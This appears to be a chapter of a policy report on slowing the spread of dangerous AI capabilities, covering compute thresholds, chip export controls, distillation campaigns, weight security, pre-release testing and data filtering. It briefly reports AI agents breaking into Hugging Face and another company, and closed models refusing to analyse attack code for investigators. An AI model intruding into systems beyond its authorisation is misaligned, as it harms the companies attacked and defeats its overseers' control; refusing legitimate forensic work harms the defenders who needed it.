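|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold of 10^26 | Missed | Missed |
| Fixed threshold of 10^25 | Found | Missed |
| One-tenth of the largest run | Found | Missed |
| Company spending above $1 billion a year | Found | Missed |
| Pretraining loss | Probably found | May be missed, because distillation can add ability after pretraining |
| Capability test | Found after training | Found, if someone tests the model |

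For dangers that start at the frontier, company spending is the most reliable trigger, and a compute threshold of 10^25 is a reasonable second one. Both can apply before a model exists, and a mistake does little harm to a company of that size. The current US threshold of 10^26 is a poor choice even for this purpose.

For hacking and biological weapons, a law that relies on any of the first four triggers would let the follower publish its model's weights untested. Only capability tests reliably identify such a dangerous model. The EU comes closest to allowing for this because the Commission can designate a model below its threshold, but it must first learn that the model is dangerous. That would require routine tests of promising models from smaller developers, including developers abroad who have no duty to submit them.

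## Export controls on chips and on model copying

The United States has no direct way to make a Chinese developer submit a model for testing. It can, however, restrict two things the developer uses: American AI chips and American models. The government controls exports of advanced chips, and American labs try to stop Chinese developers from distilling their models. Supporters of these measures have three aims, which they often run together:

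- keeping a national lead, so that American models stay better than Chinese ones
- delaying the spread of dangerous capabilities to the public
- limiting how many copies of a model a rival can run

Chip controls can limit copies more easily than they can preserve a lead or delay public access, because limiting copies only requires reducing the number of chips a rival can use. The controls preserve a lead only if the chip shortage also makes the rival's best model worse. They delay public access only if the rival is also the developer who would otherwise have published the capability first. Anthropic wants chip controls mainly to protect the lead and expects them to reduce misuse only indirectly.

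### Current rules on selling and renting chips

Until January 2026 the US Commerce Department normally refused licences to sell chips as good as Nvidia's H200 to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for the H200 and equivalent or weaker chips. An American laboratory must test the chips before export, the buyer must screen anyone who uses them remotely, and the sale must not delay orders from American customers. China can receive at most half as many of each product as customers in the United States have received. The department still normally refuses licences for faster chips.

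A limit of half the American volume is generous. If American customers had received a million H200s, China could get 500,000. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so those chips could together perform 10^26 operations in about six days. Anthropic had opposed such sales in Senate testimony a month earlier. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025), its head of national security, told a subcommittee that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the most important factor the United States could control.

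Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips in other countries, because the law covered sales and not remote use. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January to end this, but by May the Senate had not passed the bill. The Commerce Department then issued its own rule, which took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A seller now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already provide this have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on.

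"Significant" means more than 12 million points of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 has about 15,800 points, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Open models such as Kimi K2.5 needed the equivalent of 1,200 to 1,700 H100s for 100 days. If training becomes six times as efficient each year, 760 H100s could train an equally capable model in the same time less than six months later. A Chinese developer could therefore probably train such a model today without exceeding the threshold, but could not come near the scale of the largest American training runs.

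The November rule also abolished the export category for AI model weights. The Biden administration had created the category in January 2025, and the Trump administration had declined to enforce it.

### Smuggling and the bills in Congress

Some restricted chips reach China despite the controls. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026). The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached the country, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). At about 1.4 kilowatts for each H100, including cooling and networking, that would be roughly a million chips, enough for more than 30 clusters that could each perform 10^26 operations in 100 days. Even if the estimate is ten times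 too high, there would be enough chips for three such clusters.

Enforcement has been uneven. House Democrats want to know whether officials mishandled the Megaspeed case, an investigation in Singapore into the diversion of Nvidia chips (EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026)). In May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told exporters that they need a licence to supply advanced chips to a Chinese-headquartered company even if its data centre is abroad. A smuggler can evade this requirement by hiding who owns the buyer.

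Three bills would tighten the controls:

- The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have a security mechanism that can reveal illegal diversion, such as a check of the chip's location over the internet.
- The AI OVERWATCH Act, as introduced, would let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to China.
- The proposed MATCH Act would press allied countries that make chipmaking equipment to adopt controls as strict as America's.

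Senator Jim Banks got the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill in July (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). In November, negotiators were discussing the Chip Security Act as part of the same bill, whose final text was due in December.

In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) finds two weaknesses in the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. The bill gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement, and it accepts "periodic" inspections as one possible mechanism. A smuggler who knows when the inspectors are coming can move chips back for the day. Rehman is not a lawyer, but the point about inspection timing is sound. Officials could fix the problem by choosing surprise inspections or location checks, though neither would recover chips already in China.

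### The compute balance

China makes far fewer AI chips than it needs. *2028* cites an analysis of company plans which found that Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, would produce about 4% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chhabra testified that the best American chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and that American production was probably a hundred times China's. Together, his figures imply a 400-fold gap in computing power, whereas the 4% estimate implies a 25-fold gap. The two estimates refer to different years and different sets of chips, but such a large discrepancy within one company's statements is a reason to treat both as rough.

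China's main obstacle is chipmaking equipment, because ASML cannot legally sell it the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. Chinese companies also struggle to make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. Electricity is much less of a problem, since China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States.

Critics warn that the controls push China to build its own chip industry. Anthropic replies that Beijing was spending heavily on chips before the controls began, and that Huawei is falling further behind. But Huawei's output could still grow while its share falls. If Nvidia's production tripled between 2026 and 2027 and Huawei's share dropped from 4% to 2%, Huawei's production would grow by half.

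A national lead depends on a country's share of chips, but reaching a capability that becomes dangerous at a fixed level depends on the absolute number. If Nvidia sold the equivalent of ten million H100s in 2026, Huawei's 4% would equal 400,000, enough for 13 simultaneous training runs of 10^26 operations each. Chinese developers need many of those chips to serve customers, and they would have to make the chips work well together. But even perfect controls would leave China with enough computing power to reach most capabilities that exist today.

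### What the gap in chips is worth in months

Anthropic hopes that tighter controls and an end to large-scale distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. The earlier formula for a follower's wait gives a way to check this. If a leader has R times the follower's compute and efficiency grows by a factor of a each year, the follower is behind by:

log R / log a years

| Compute advantage | Where the figure comes from | Lag at sixfold yearly growth | Lag at threefold yearly growth |
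|---|---|---|---|
| 7 times | Installed capacity, United States against China | 13 months | 21 months |
| 11 times | Study cited by Anthropic, assuming tighter controls | 16 months | 26 months |
| 25 times | Huawei's output against Nvidia's, 2026 | 22 months | 35 months |
| 50 times | Huawei's output against Nvidia's, 2027 | 26 months | 43 months |

The hoped-for lead is therefore plausible on chips alone. But the measured lead is already much shorter than the chip gap would suggest, and widening that gap from seven to eleven times would add only three months at the sixfold annual rate. Most of the extra lead would have to come from blocking the other ways Chinese developers catch up, such as distillation and rented chips.

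The formula also treats each country as one developer. American companies divide their chips among several competing labs and hundreds of millions of customers, so a Chinese lab that concentrated its chips on one training run would be closer to the American labs than the national totals suggest. Export controls work slowly because a developer keeps the chips it already has.

Many critics of export controls argue that chip shortages make Chinese engineers more inventive, and DeepSeek's cheap and capable model seemed to confirm this when it attracted worldwide attention in early 2025. Just Security argues that engineering only partly explained the model's success. It reports that OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek's staff had bypassed OpenAI's access restrictions to harvest its models' outputs. Anthropic adds that better algorithms make compute more valuable rather than replacing it.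 Researchers also need compute for the experiments that lead to better algorithms, and a country with more chips can run more of them.

An American lab with ten times the chips can also use a published Chinese method, so it keeps its tenfold advantage. But the method brings a given level of capability within reach of more developers.

### From a weaker follower to a later release

If controls halved the compute of the developers who publish the best open models, those developers would reach each capability about 4.6 months later at the sixfold rate. Cutting their compute to a quarter would delay them by about nine months, which would give defenders a lot of extra time.

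However, the public would have to wait that long only if nobody else published an equivalent model first. In Raschka's comparison of general ability, Amazon Ergo, an open model from an American company, was 84 days behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. Without Chinese open models, the public would have waited only about 84 days longer for that level of ability. The gap may be larger for hacking, and Amazon might have taken longer without methods that Chinese labs published. Chip controls against China don't delay American open models, which need different rules.

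Developers' decisions about what to publish matter as much as their abilities. Anthropic observed in May that Chinese labs seemed to be keeping more of their best models private. If that continued, public access would come later even without any loss of chips. Six months later, though, Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro. Chip controls might even encourage publication, since a developer without enough chips to serve its customers can let other companies run the model.

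*You Can't Export-Control the Future*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, argues from the spread of open models that AI is more like malware than uranium, because people can easily copy and adapt it. It recommends that policy concentrate on the places where people use models, such as cloud services and security systems. It also suggests that some arguments for controls may confuse national security with protection for established companies. The comparison with malware is apt for weights that anyone can download, but much less apt for chips, which are physical goods that a rival state needs in great numbers to run a model on a very large scale.

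### Limiting the number of copies

A rival with an equally good model still needs chips to run it. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro fill the memory of about twenty H200s. A country with 500,000 of these chips could run 25,000 copies, each working on several tasks at once, and a country with five million could run 250,000. The difference matters for any task that benefits from more workers, such as surveillance of a large population, a state's hacking campaign against thousands of targets, or automated AI research.

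This is the aim that controls serve best, because it doesn't depend on what happens during training. Even a state that stole the weights of an American model would face the same limit. The controls would also help preserve a lead if AI systems did most AI research, since the country with more chips could run more of those systems.

But the limit only holds the rival back relative to the leader. If better methods let each chip run three times as many copies of an equally capable model after a year, the rival's existing chips can do three times as much work. The leader's chips can too, so the ratio between them stays the same while the rival's total keeps growing.

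The controls also do little against anyone who needs only a few copies. Faisal puts the cost of a successful attack with Kimi K3.1 Pro in AISI's tests at about $42, so a thousand would cost a criminal group about $42,000. Once a developer has published a model's weights, data centres anywhere can run it for their own customers. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese labs to respond to the November rule by training at home and running their models for customers overseas.

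### Distillation campaigns

Developers can also make up for a shortage of chips by copying what a stronger model has learned. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the details of the company's February accusation against three Chinese labs, which allegedly held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

| Developer | Exchanges | What the developer sought |
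|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming and use of software tools |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, programming, tool use and computer vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and politically safe replies |

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the labs used resellers with large networks of accounts. When Anthropic banned one account, another took its place. Anthropic traced the campaigns through internet addresses, payment methods and other records, but outsiders cannot check most of this evidence. Fortune (2026) noted that illicit copying is hard to distinguish from standard industry practice, since American labs also distil their own models to make cheaper versions.

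Detection is difficult because the average account sends no more than an ordinary customer might. Sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts is about 670 per account, or seven a day over three months. Anthropic therefore looks for patterns across accounts, such as thousands of similar prompts aimed at one skill. It also shares warning signs with other labs, checks some kinds of customer more strictly, and is working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training other models.

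These measures can slow the collection of new answers but cannot take back those already collected. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because a team can keep the answer to one expensive query and train on it repeatedly (AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026)). New models remain the most valuable source. When Anthropic released one during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

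Chip controls limit large-scale distillation, which Anthropic says requires advanced chips, but no export control could prevent distillation on a small scale. For example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used those to improve Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, which has 72 billion parameters. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. If each example had 5,000 tokens, training on all of them once would take about 2.3 × 10^19 operations, or 16 hours on a single H100.

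Distillers need chips more for pretraining their own model than for training it on the stronger model's outputs. If the 16 million exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens, they would total 32 billion tokens, about 0.3% of the ten trillion or more that a large model is pretrained on. The developer still needs the compute for that pretraining. Reinforcement learning on tasks written by the stronger model can also use a lot of compute. A chip shortage therefore limits distillers, but mainly by limiting the models they start from.

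### How much distillation explains

In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, The Next Web reported. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

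Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings and other documents, and found that distillation had moved from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. Its earlier review of more than 80 papers and patents found that military researchers had trained Chinese systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models (AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026)). These documents show that the practice is common but not how much it contributed to the best Chinese models, and many projects in the larger review built small, cheap models for particular jobs.

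Anthropic's own figures give some support to the people close to the developers. MiniMax did far more of the detected copying than Moonshot or DeepSeek, yet Moonshot published the strongest open model of late 2026, and DeepSeek was among the leaders with less than 1% of the detected exchanges. Undetected campaigns and copying from other American models could change this comparison, and a few well-chosen answers may be more useful than millions of routine ones. The official's claim is therefore possible but unproven. If distillation is only one factor among several, ending it would lengthen the American lead by less than Washington expects. How much followers would slow down along with the leaders also depends on how much they rely on distillation.

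The US government currently has few legal tools against distillation. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid most use of their outputs to train competing models, but distillation as such is not illegal. A House committee has unanimously approved a bill against the practice, and Anthropic wants Congress to make distillation campaigns clearly unlawful. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property but made no concrete commitments.

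### China's draft controls

China proposed new export controls of its own on 16 October 2026. Its commerce and science ministries would add 40 technologies to the country's export control list, 23 of them in AI. The draft would ban exports of 14 of the 40 and restrict the other 26, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The banned group includes core technology from large models trained on sensitive state data, and from AI agents that serve national defence, critical infrastructure or central government work. The commerce ministry described the revision as routine and not directed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*.

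China's draft export controls on AI distinguish between handing over a technology and selling access to it. A company would need permission to deploy a model on computers abroad if the model contains restricted technology, but foreigners could still use such a model through a website or programming interface (AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026)). The draft is not final, but companies have had to register some transfers in advance since the day it appeared (EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026)).

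The draft would exempt technology that is already public through open-source releases or scientific papers, and would put new open-source exports through a simplified licensing process. Published models would therefore stay available, and the draft as written would make new open-source releases only slightly harder.

But even a simple licence requirement would give China a chance to stop a release, which the United States cannot do by withholding chips. If Chinese officials refused to license the weights of a model that was unusually good at hacking, they would delay public access however many chips its developer had. They may also want to approve releases, because free models serve a strategy Chhabra describes, in which China spreads its AI products around the world as alternatives to Western ones. They would be most likely to make an exception for models that could help someone build biological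 weapons. Anthropic thinks limited cooperation with China against these weapons may be possible, because a pandemic would threaten China too.

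## Restricting access to dangerous models

Non-proliferation means trying to prevent most people and groups from getting a dangerous capability. Chinese officials would be practising it if they refused to license the release of a dangerous model. American companies do something similar when they sell their strongest models only to selected customers and guard the weights. Few people object to such limits for a few months, but there is disagreement about whether the limits can last and how much they reduce freedom.

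### Denial or adaptation

Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states deter each other with the threat of sabotage, but they rely on non-proliferation against terrorists. They want controls on chips and weights, and safeguards built into the models that companies sell. They think that publishing a model that can help build weapons of mass destruction may be far worse than losing it to a rival superpower, because terrorists are much more likely than a superpower to make a bioweapon. They therefore suggest an international ban on publishing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist.

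Toner accepts most of the premises: advanced AI could make devastating attacks much easier, some people would attempt them, society can't reliably stop them, and a single success could kill thousands or millions. But she rejects the conclusion that governments must deny access indefinitely. Because any given capability gets cheaper to reproduce, lasting denial would need ever more intrusive inspections and would still become less effective. A task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

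Toner would rather treat the time before a capability spreads as an "adaptation buffer", in which society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide access, and testers can lengthen it by forecasting a capability earlier. She supports the existing practice of keeping new frontier models private until open equivalents appear. Her argument covers only misuse of a fixed capability, not policies aimed at the frontier or the danger of losing control of AI.

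The two positions are closer than they look. Hendrycks and colleagues write that non-proliferation "is not a permanent solution to malicious use" and that it gives policymakers time to make society more resilient. When Toner questions other advocates, many say they want only a year or two of delay. The two sides still disagree about which controls do more good than harm and when governments should lift them.

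### The cost of extraordinary measures

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examine that cost in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call a government intervention extraordinary to the extent that it does three things:

- It restricts an activity before anyone has shown that the activity causes harm.
- It burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm.
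- It bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency order.

Preventing the spread of nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy, inspections and even military confrontation. It was somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. Kapoor and Narayanan see no such physical bottleneck in AI, since the core techniques are well known and rival states can match the most advanced models within months. They expect that a government determined to restrict access anyway would add one control after another, from limits on open-weight models to licences for every release.

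The American government once tried to restrict encryption software. It imposed export controls and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer, but court rulings and executive action later reversed the policy. Encryption then became the basis of online banking and shopping.

The point about bottlenecks is right for models that people can already download, but overstated for frontier models, which still take tens of thousands of chips to develop. The comparison with encryption is also limited, because encryption mainly protects its users, whereas a model that can design a virus doesn't protect anyone until somebody has made and distributed a vaccine.

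Kapoor and Narayanan accept that milder measures, such as voluntary testing before release, could give defenders more time. They estimate that non-proliferation can gain a few months at most. The value of that time depends on how soon the defences will be ready. Suppose an open model with a new capability is due in six months and, until defences are in place, each month of public access carries a 2% chance of catastrophe.

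| Time needed to build defences | Risk without a delay | Risk with a three-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 11% | 6% |
| 5 years | 66% | 64% |

A short delay nearly halves the risk if defenders are almost ready, but hardly changes it if they have years of work left. It doesn't reduce the risk at all if defenders respond by working more slowly and finish three months later. So Toner and her opponents could both support a short delay, provided that defenders use the time to prepare.

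For hacking, some of that time has already passed. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was speeding up attacks. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) interprets the warning as an admission that governments can no longer keep powerful hacking tools from malicious users.

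### Protecting weights from theft

A company that withholds a model has to stop both hackers and employees from stealing it. An employee might leak the weights because they believe everyone should have them, or a foreign government might pressure a researcher visiting their home country. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend giving as few people as possible access to the weights, and changing the law so that companies can check new staff more thoroughly.

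They want security that would stop terrorists and disloyal insiders, but not necessarily the most capable states. Closing every route to a superpower's spies could take years. It might also mean removing Chinese nationals, who make up more than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies, which would send skilled people to competitors abroad. Anthropic's current policy sets out more ambitious recommendations for the industry. According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, it recommends protection against insiders up to and including the chief executive, and names the second-highest of RAND's five security levels.

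Restricting access to dangerous models works only as well as the security of the least careful company. If five companies hold equally dangerous models and each has a 5% chance of a leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 23%. A thief who posts the weights online gives the capability to everyone, so good security is most valuable in the months when only a few companies have the capability. Security does not stop a developer from choosing to publish its model.

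### Testing before release

In most countries, developers currently decide for themselves whether to publish a model. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that one company can therefore publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. They add that licence terms offer little protection, since Chinese military researchers allegedly used Meta's open models even though the licence prohibited it. They propose tiered access, with developers sharing a model more widely only as evidence of its safety accumulates.

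Mandatory testing would make this a rule. Anthropic wants it to cover both open and closed models, exempt less capable ones such as those from startups and universities, and apply worldwide, which would require China's agreement. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recommends that governments strengthen public institutions so they can test models before release. Hendrycks and colleagues also favor involving governments, because much of the knowledge needed to test for weapons risks is classified.

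The same test can still have different results for open and closed models. Suppose two models are equally good at designing pathogens and both refuse to do it. The closed model might pass because its developer can monitor requests and repair the safeguards, but the open model should fail because users can remove them. A fair tester would therefore have to try removing the open model's safeguards. Lawfare warns that the threshold for clearing an open model may be "prohibitively high" for this reason.

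That would in practice ban open weights for models above some level of danger, even if the law never mentioned them. Treating open models more strictly is reasonable where they are more dangerous, but regulators should announce in advance what developers have to show about an open model, so that they can design for it. Regulators also need a margin for error because, as Toner notes, a new technique could suddenly make models already downloaded much better at hacking.

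### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights

An open model could pass a strict test if it had never learned the dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues removed text on dual-use biology (which has both peaceful and harmful uses) from the training data. The models kept their general abilities but did poorly on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological threats. They also resisted attempts to restore that knowledge by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens.

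This is much better than refusal training, but the attack took little compute. Training a model with seven billion parameters on 300 million tokens takes about 1.3 × 10^19 operations, or nine hours on one H100. A determined group could afford far more. Collecting enough suitable text might be harder than paying for the chips, and a larger model would take proportionally more compute to retrain. A filtered model can also use information in its prompt, so a user who gives it the missing papers may get some of the help the filter was meant to prevent.

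Developers of specialised biological models already rely on filtering their training data. The makers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes animals and plants). ESM3-open, a protein model, was trained without a large set of viral proteins. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that nobody had yet established how well filtering withstands tampering in biological models. For language models, it cites experiments by Rathi and Radford in which filtering reduced ability in the filtered subject more in larger models. This result is encouraging, but their largest model had only 1.8 billion parameters, less than a thousandth as many as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

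Anthropic also mentions research with the company AE Studio on modular training. Such methods are generally meant to confine a kind of knowledge to one part of a model, so that the developer can leave that part out of the published version.

All these methods work better for biology than for hacking. A model can program well without knowing how to culture a virus, but Lawfare notes that Mythos's advanced hacking ability emerged from training in software engineering. A developer who filtered out everything useful for a cyberattack would also remove much of what makes the model worth downloading.

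### The open-weights letter

In July 2026, companies argued publicly over whether open models should be restricted. Moonshot had just released Kimi K3, and the Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese labs accused of distillation (Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026)). In response, Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated 24 July, urged policymakers to avoid premature restrictions. Willison counted 235 company signatories. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, leaving Anthropic the only frontier lab that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

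The signatories admit that developers lose control of published weights and can hardly trace or reverse modified versions. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that outside researchers can find and fix flaws in a model they can inspect. They add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates "single points of failure".

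An incident that month supported the point about defenders. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, American closed models refused to analyse the attackers' code. The Next Web reports that the open model GLM-5.2 did the forensic work instead, reviewing more than 17,000 actions. A closed developer could have avoided the refusals by giving verified investigators a less restricted model, but the investigators needed help at once.

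Amodei replied for Anthropic three days after the letter's date. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights and that open models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition but would not stop terrorists, whom the ban would be unlikely to cover. He disagreed with the signatories about safety, thinking it at least as likely that open weights make safeguards harder to develop and that wide access helps attackers more than defenders, especially in biology.

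Both sides have commercial interests. Nvidia, whose chief executive led the campaign, sells chips to anyone who wants to run an open model, while Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Google and OpenAI also depend on closed models, but signing didn't oblige them to publish anything.

The signatories support rigorous evaluation, and Amodei wants testing to settle how risky open models are, but they differ on how much evidence a government needs before it restricts a model. The signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". Waiting for some evidence of harm can be reasonable for hacking, where most attacks do limited damage, but not for a pandemic virus, because the first outbreak could kill millions and the model's weights would already be public. A dangerous result in a controlled test should be enough to stop publication.

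### Following a rival's release

Once someone has published a dangerous model, other developers have less reason to withhold an equally capable one. This is marginal-risk reasoning, which means judging a model by the danger it adds to what already exists instead of by the total danger. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found the idea in the safety frameworks of at least six companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

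Under a clause OpenAI introduced in April 2025, the company may adjust its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must confirm that the risks have really changed, admit the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the competitor. Anthropic's policy of May 2025 had a similar clause, which also committed the company to lobbying the US government for regulation.

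Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model, refused none of AISI's hacking tasks, so a closed model that is no better at hacking prevents few attacks by refusing. But GPT-6.2 Astra can do things that no public model can, so its safeguards still matter. Marginal-risk reasoning can justify relaxing them only for tasks that an open model can already do.

According to Williams and colleagues, even adding a second model that is only as capable as the first avoids increasing misuse only if attackers know about the riskier model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both together. The third condition is unlikely to hold, because different models have different strengths. Accidents also increase with the number of users, so a second chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice harms more people. The chances of losing control can add up too. If each of two models carries a 1% chance of disaster,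 the total could be nearly 2%.

Companies can also misjudge their competitors. They have trouble measuring their own models and know less about anyone else's, particularly about safeguards that a competitor keeps confidential.

The clauses can loosen standards in two ways. First, the least careful company sets the standard. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 99% of dangerous requests and a competitor's block 90%. OpenAI could drop to 91% and still be ahead, though it would then let through nine times as many dangerous requests as before. If the competitor then fell to 80%, OpenAI could follow to 81%. The condition about overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but the company itself decides what counts as a meaningful increase in risk.

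In the second, many small increases add up. If each release is allowed to raise the total risk by 5% over what exists at the time, the risk can be 63% higher after ten releases and more than two and a half times as high after twenty. Each decision looks harmless because earlier releases have already raised the baseline. Companies could avoid this by measuring risk against a fixed date, such as the models available in 2023. Anthropic's newer policy is a step in this direction. According to Mowshowitz, risk reports under the policy should describe the absolute danger even when the marginal danger is small.

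By mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, some by making the pledge depend on competitors, according to Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* concludes that companies tend not to keep such commitments when they conflict with releasing a model.

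Companies have tightened some safeguards too. In August OpenAI said it was rewriting its framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, and that it was adding monitoring and starting safeguards earlier in development (Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026)). By then its agents had broken into another company and tests had suggested that Astra might be critically dangerous. A company seems more willing to tighten its rules when its own model has caused trouble than when a competitor is about to overtake it. A legal minimum for every developer would stop a careless competitor from pushing the others to weaken their safeguards, at least in the countries that enforce it.

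### Who decides who gets access

Restricting access to a model gives power to whoever controls that access. Export controls barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which led Anthropic to shut off both models in June 2026 (Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026)). Security experts, including leaders from Adobe, Nvidia and Zoom, called the ban "dangerous" because it hampered work to protect the internet (The Independent's *Cyber security experts warn White House of ‘dangerous’ Anthropic ban* (2026)). Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 the day after Fable 5 went offline and cited the ban as proof that customers couldn't rely on American models, and its shares rose by 33%.

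The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that export controls and restricted releases could concentrate power in a few companies and American agencies, and divert money and attention from repairing weak computer systems. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether restricting one provider controls a capability or only determines who can use it easily. For example, a hospital may have to wait for permission to use the best closed model while criminals use an open one.

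Open weights only partly remedy concentrated power. Even if a few companies published every model they had built up to a year ago, they would still have the strongest models and most of the chips. But an open model gives customers an alternative when a company raises its prices or a government cuts off their access, and lasting limits on open weights would remove that alternative.

How much power a restriction concentrates depends a good deal on its form. An official who can approve or block each release at will can reward friendly companies and punish critics. A published test leaves less room for favouritism, because any developer whose model passes may release it. With an expiry date, the government would also have to justify the restriction again once equally capable models were public.

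Narrow restrictions take less away from the public than broad ones. If filtering works as well in large models as in O'Brien's experiments, a developer could release a model with nearly all its capabilities and withhold only the knowledge most useful for making a pathogen. Few people would lose anything they need, and virologists could apply for access to a complete version on the developer's servers. Nobody has found a comparably narrow way to restrict hacking, so keeping that ability from criminals still means denying everyone else a model that is very good at programming.

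## Preparing defences before a capability becomes widely available

Restricting a dangerous model gains time, which helps only if somebody uses it to build defences. Those defences also have to reach the systems people actually use before attackers get the capability. As a condition:

a + f + b + i < g

Here g is the diffusion gap, a is the delay before defenders can use the new model, f is the time they need to find a weakness, b is the time to build a fix, and i is the time to install it.

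Suppose open-weight models reach a hacking capability five months after a leading company does, and the company gives defenders its model at once. If a fix takes two weeks to write and six weeks to install, defenders have time to fix any flaw they find in the first three months. A flaw they find in the fourth month will still be unpatched on many machines when the open-weight model comes out.

Queues make the condition harder to meet. A volunteer who receives 20 reports on the same day and needs two weeks for each fix finishes the last fix after 40 weeks. After five months, about half of the flaws are still unfixed.

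### Avoidance, defence and remedy

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) offer a way to classify the possible defences. They define adaptation as reducing the harm from a capability while taking its existence and spread as given. Like Toner, they expect adaptation to matter more as training gets cheaper.

Bernardi and colleagues break the path to harm into five steps: somebody develops a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has a wider impact. Society can adapt at each of the last three steps. Avoidance makes a harmful use harder to attempt, defence makes an attempt less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage if it does. The paper applies this framework to election manipulation, cyberterrorism and loss of control, but it also fits pandemics.

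| | Hacking | Pandemic virus |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Agreements to prosecute hackers across borders, better detection of intrusions | Screening of DNA orders, controls on dangerous samples |
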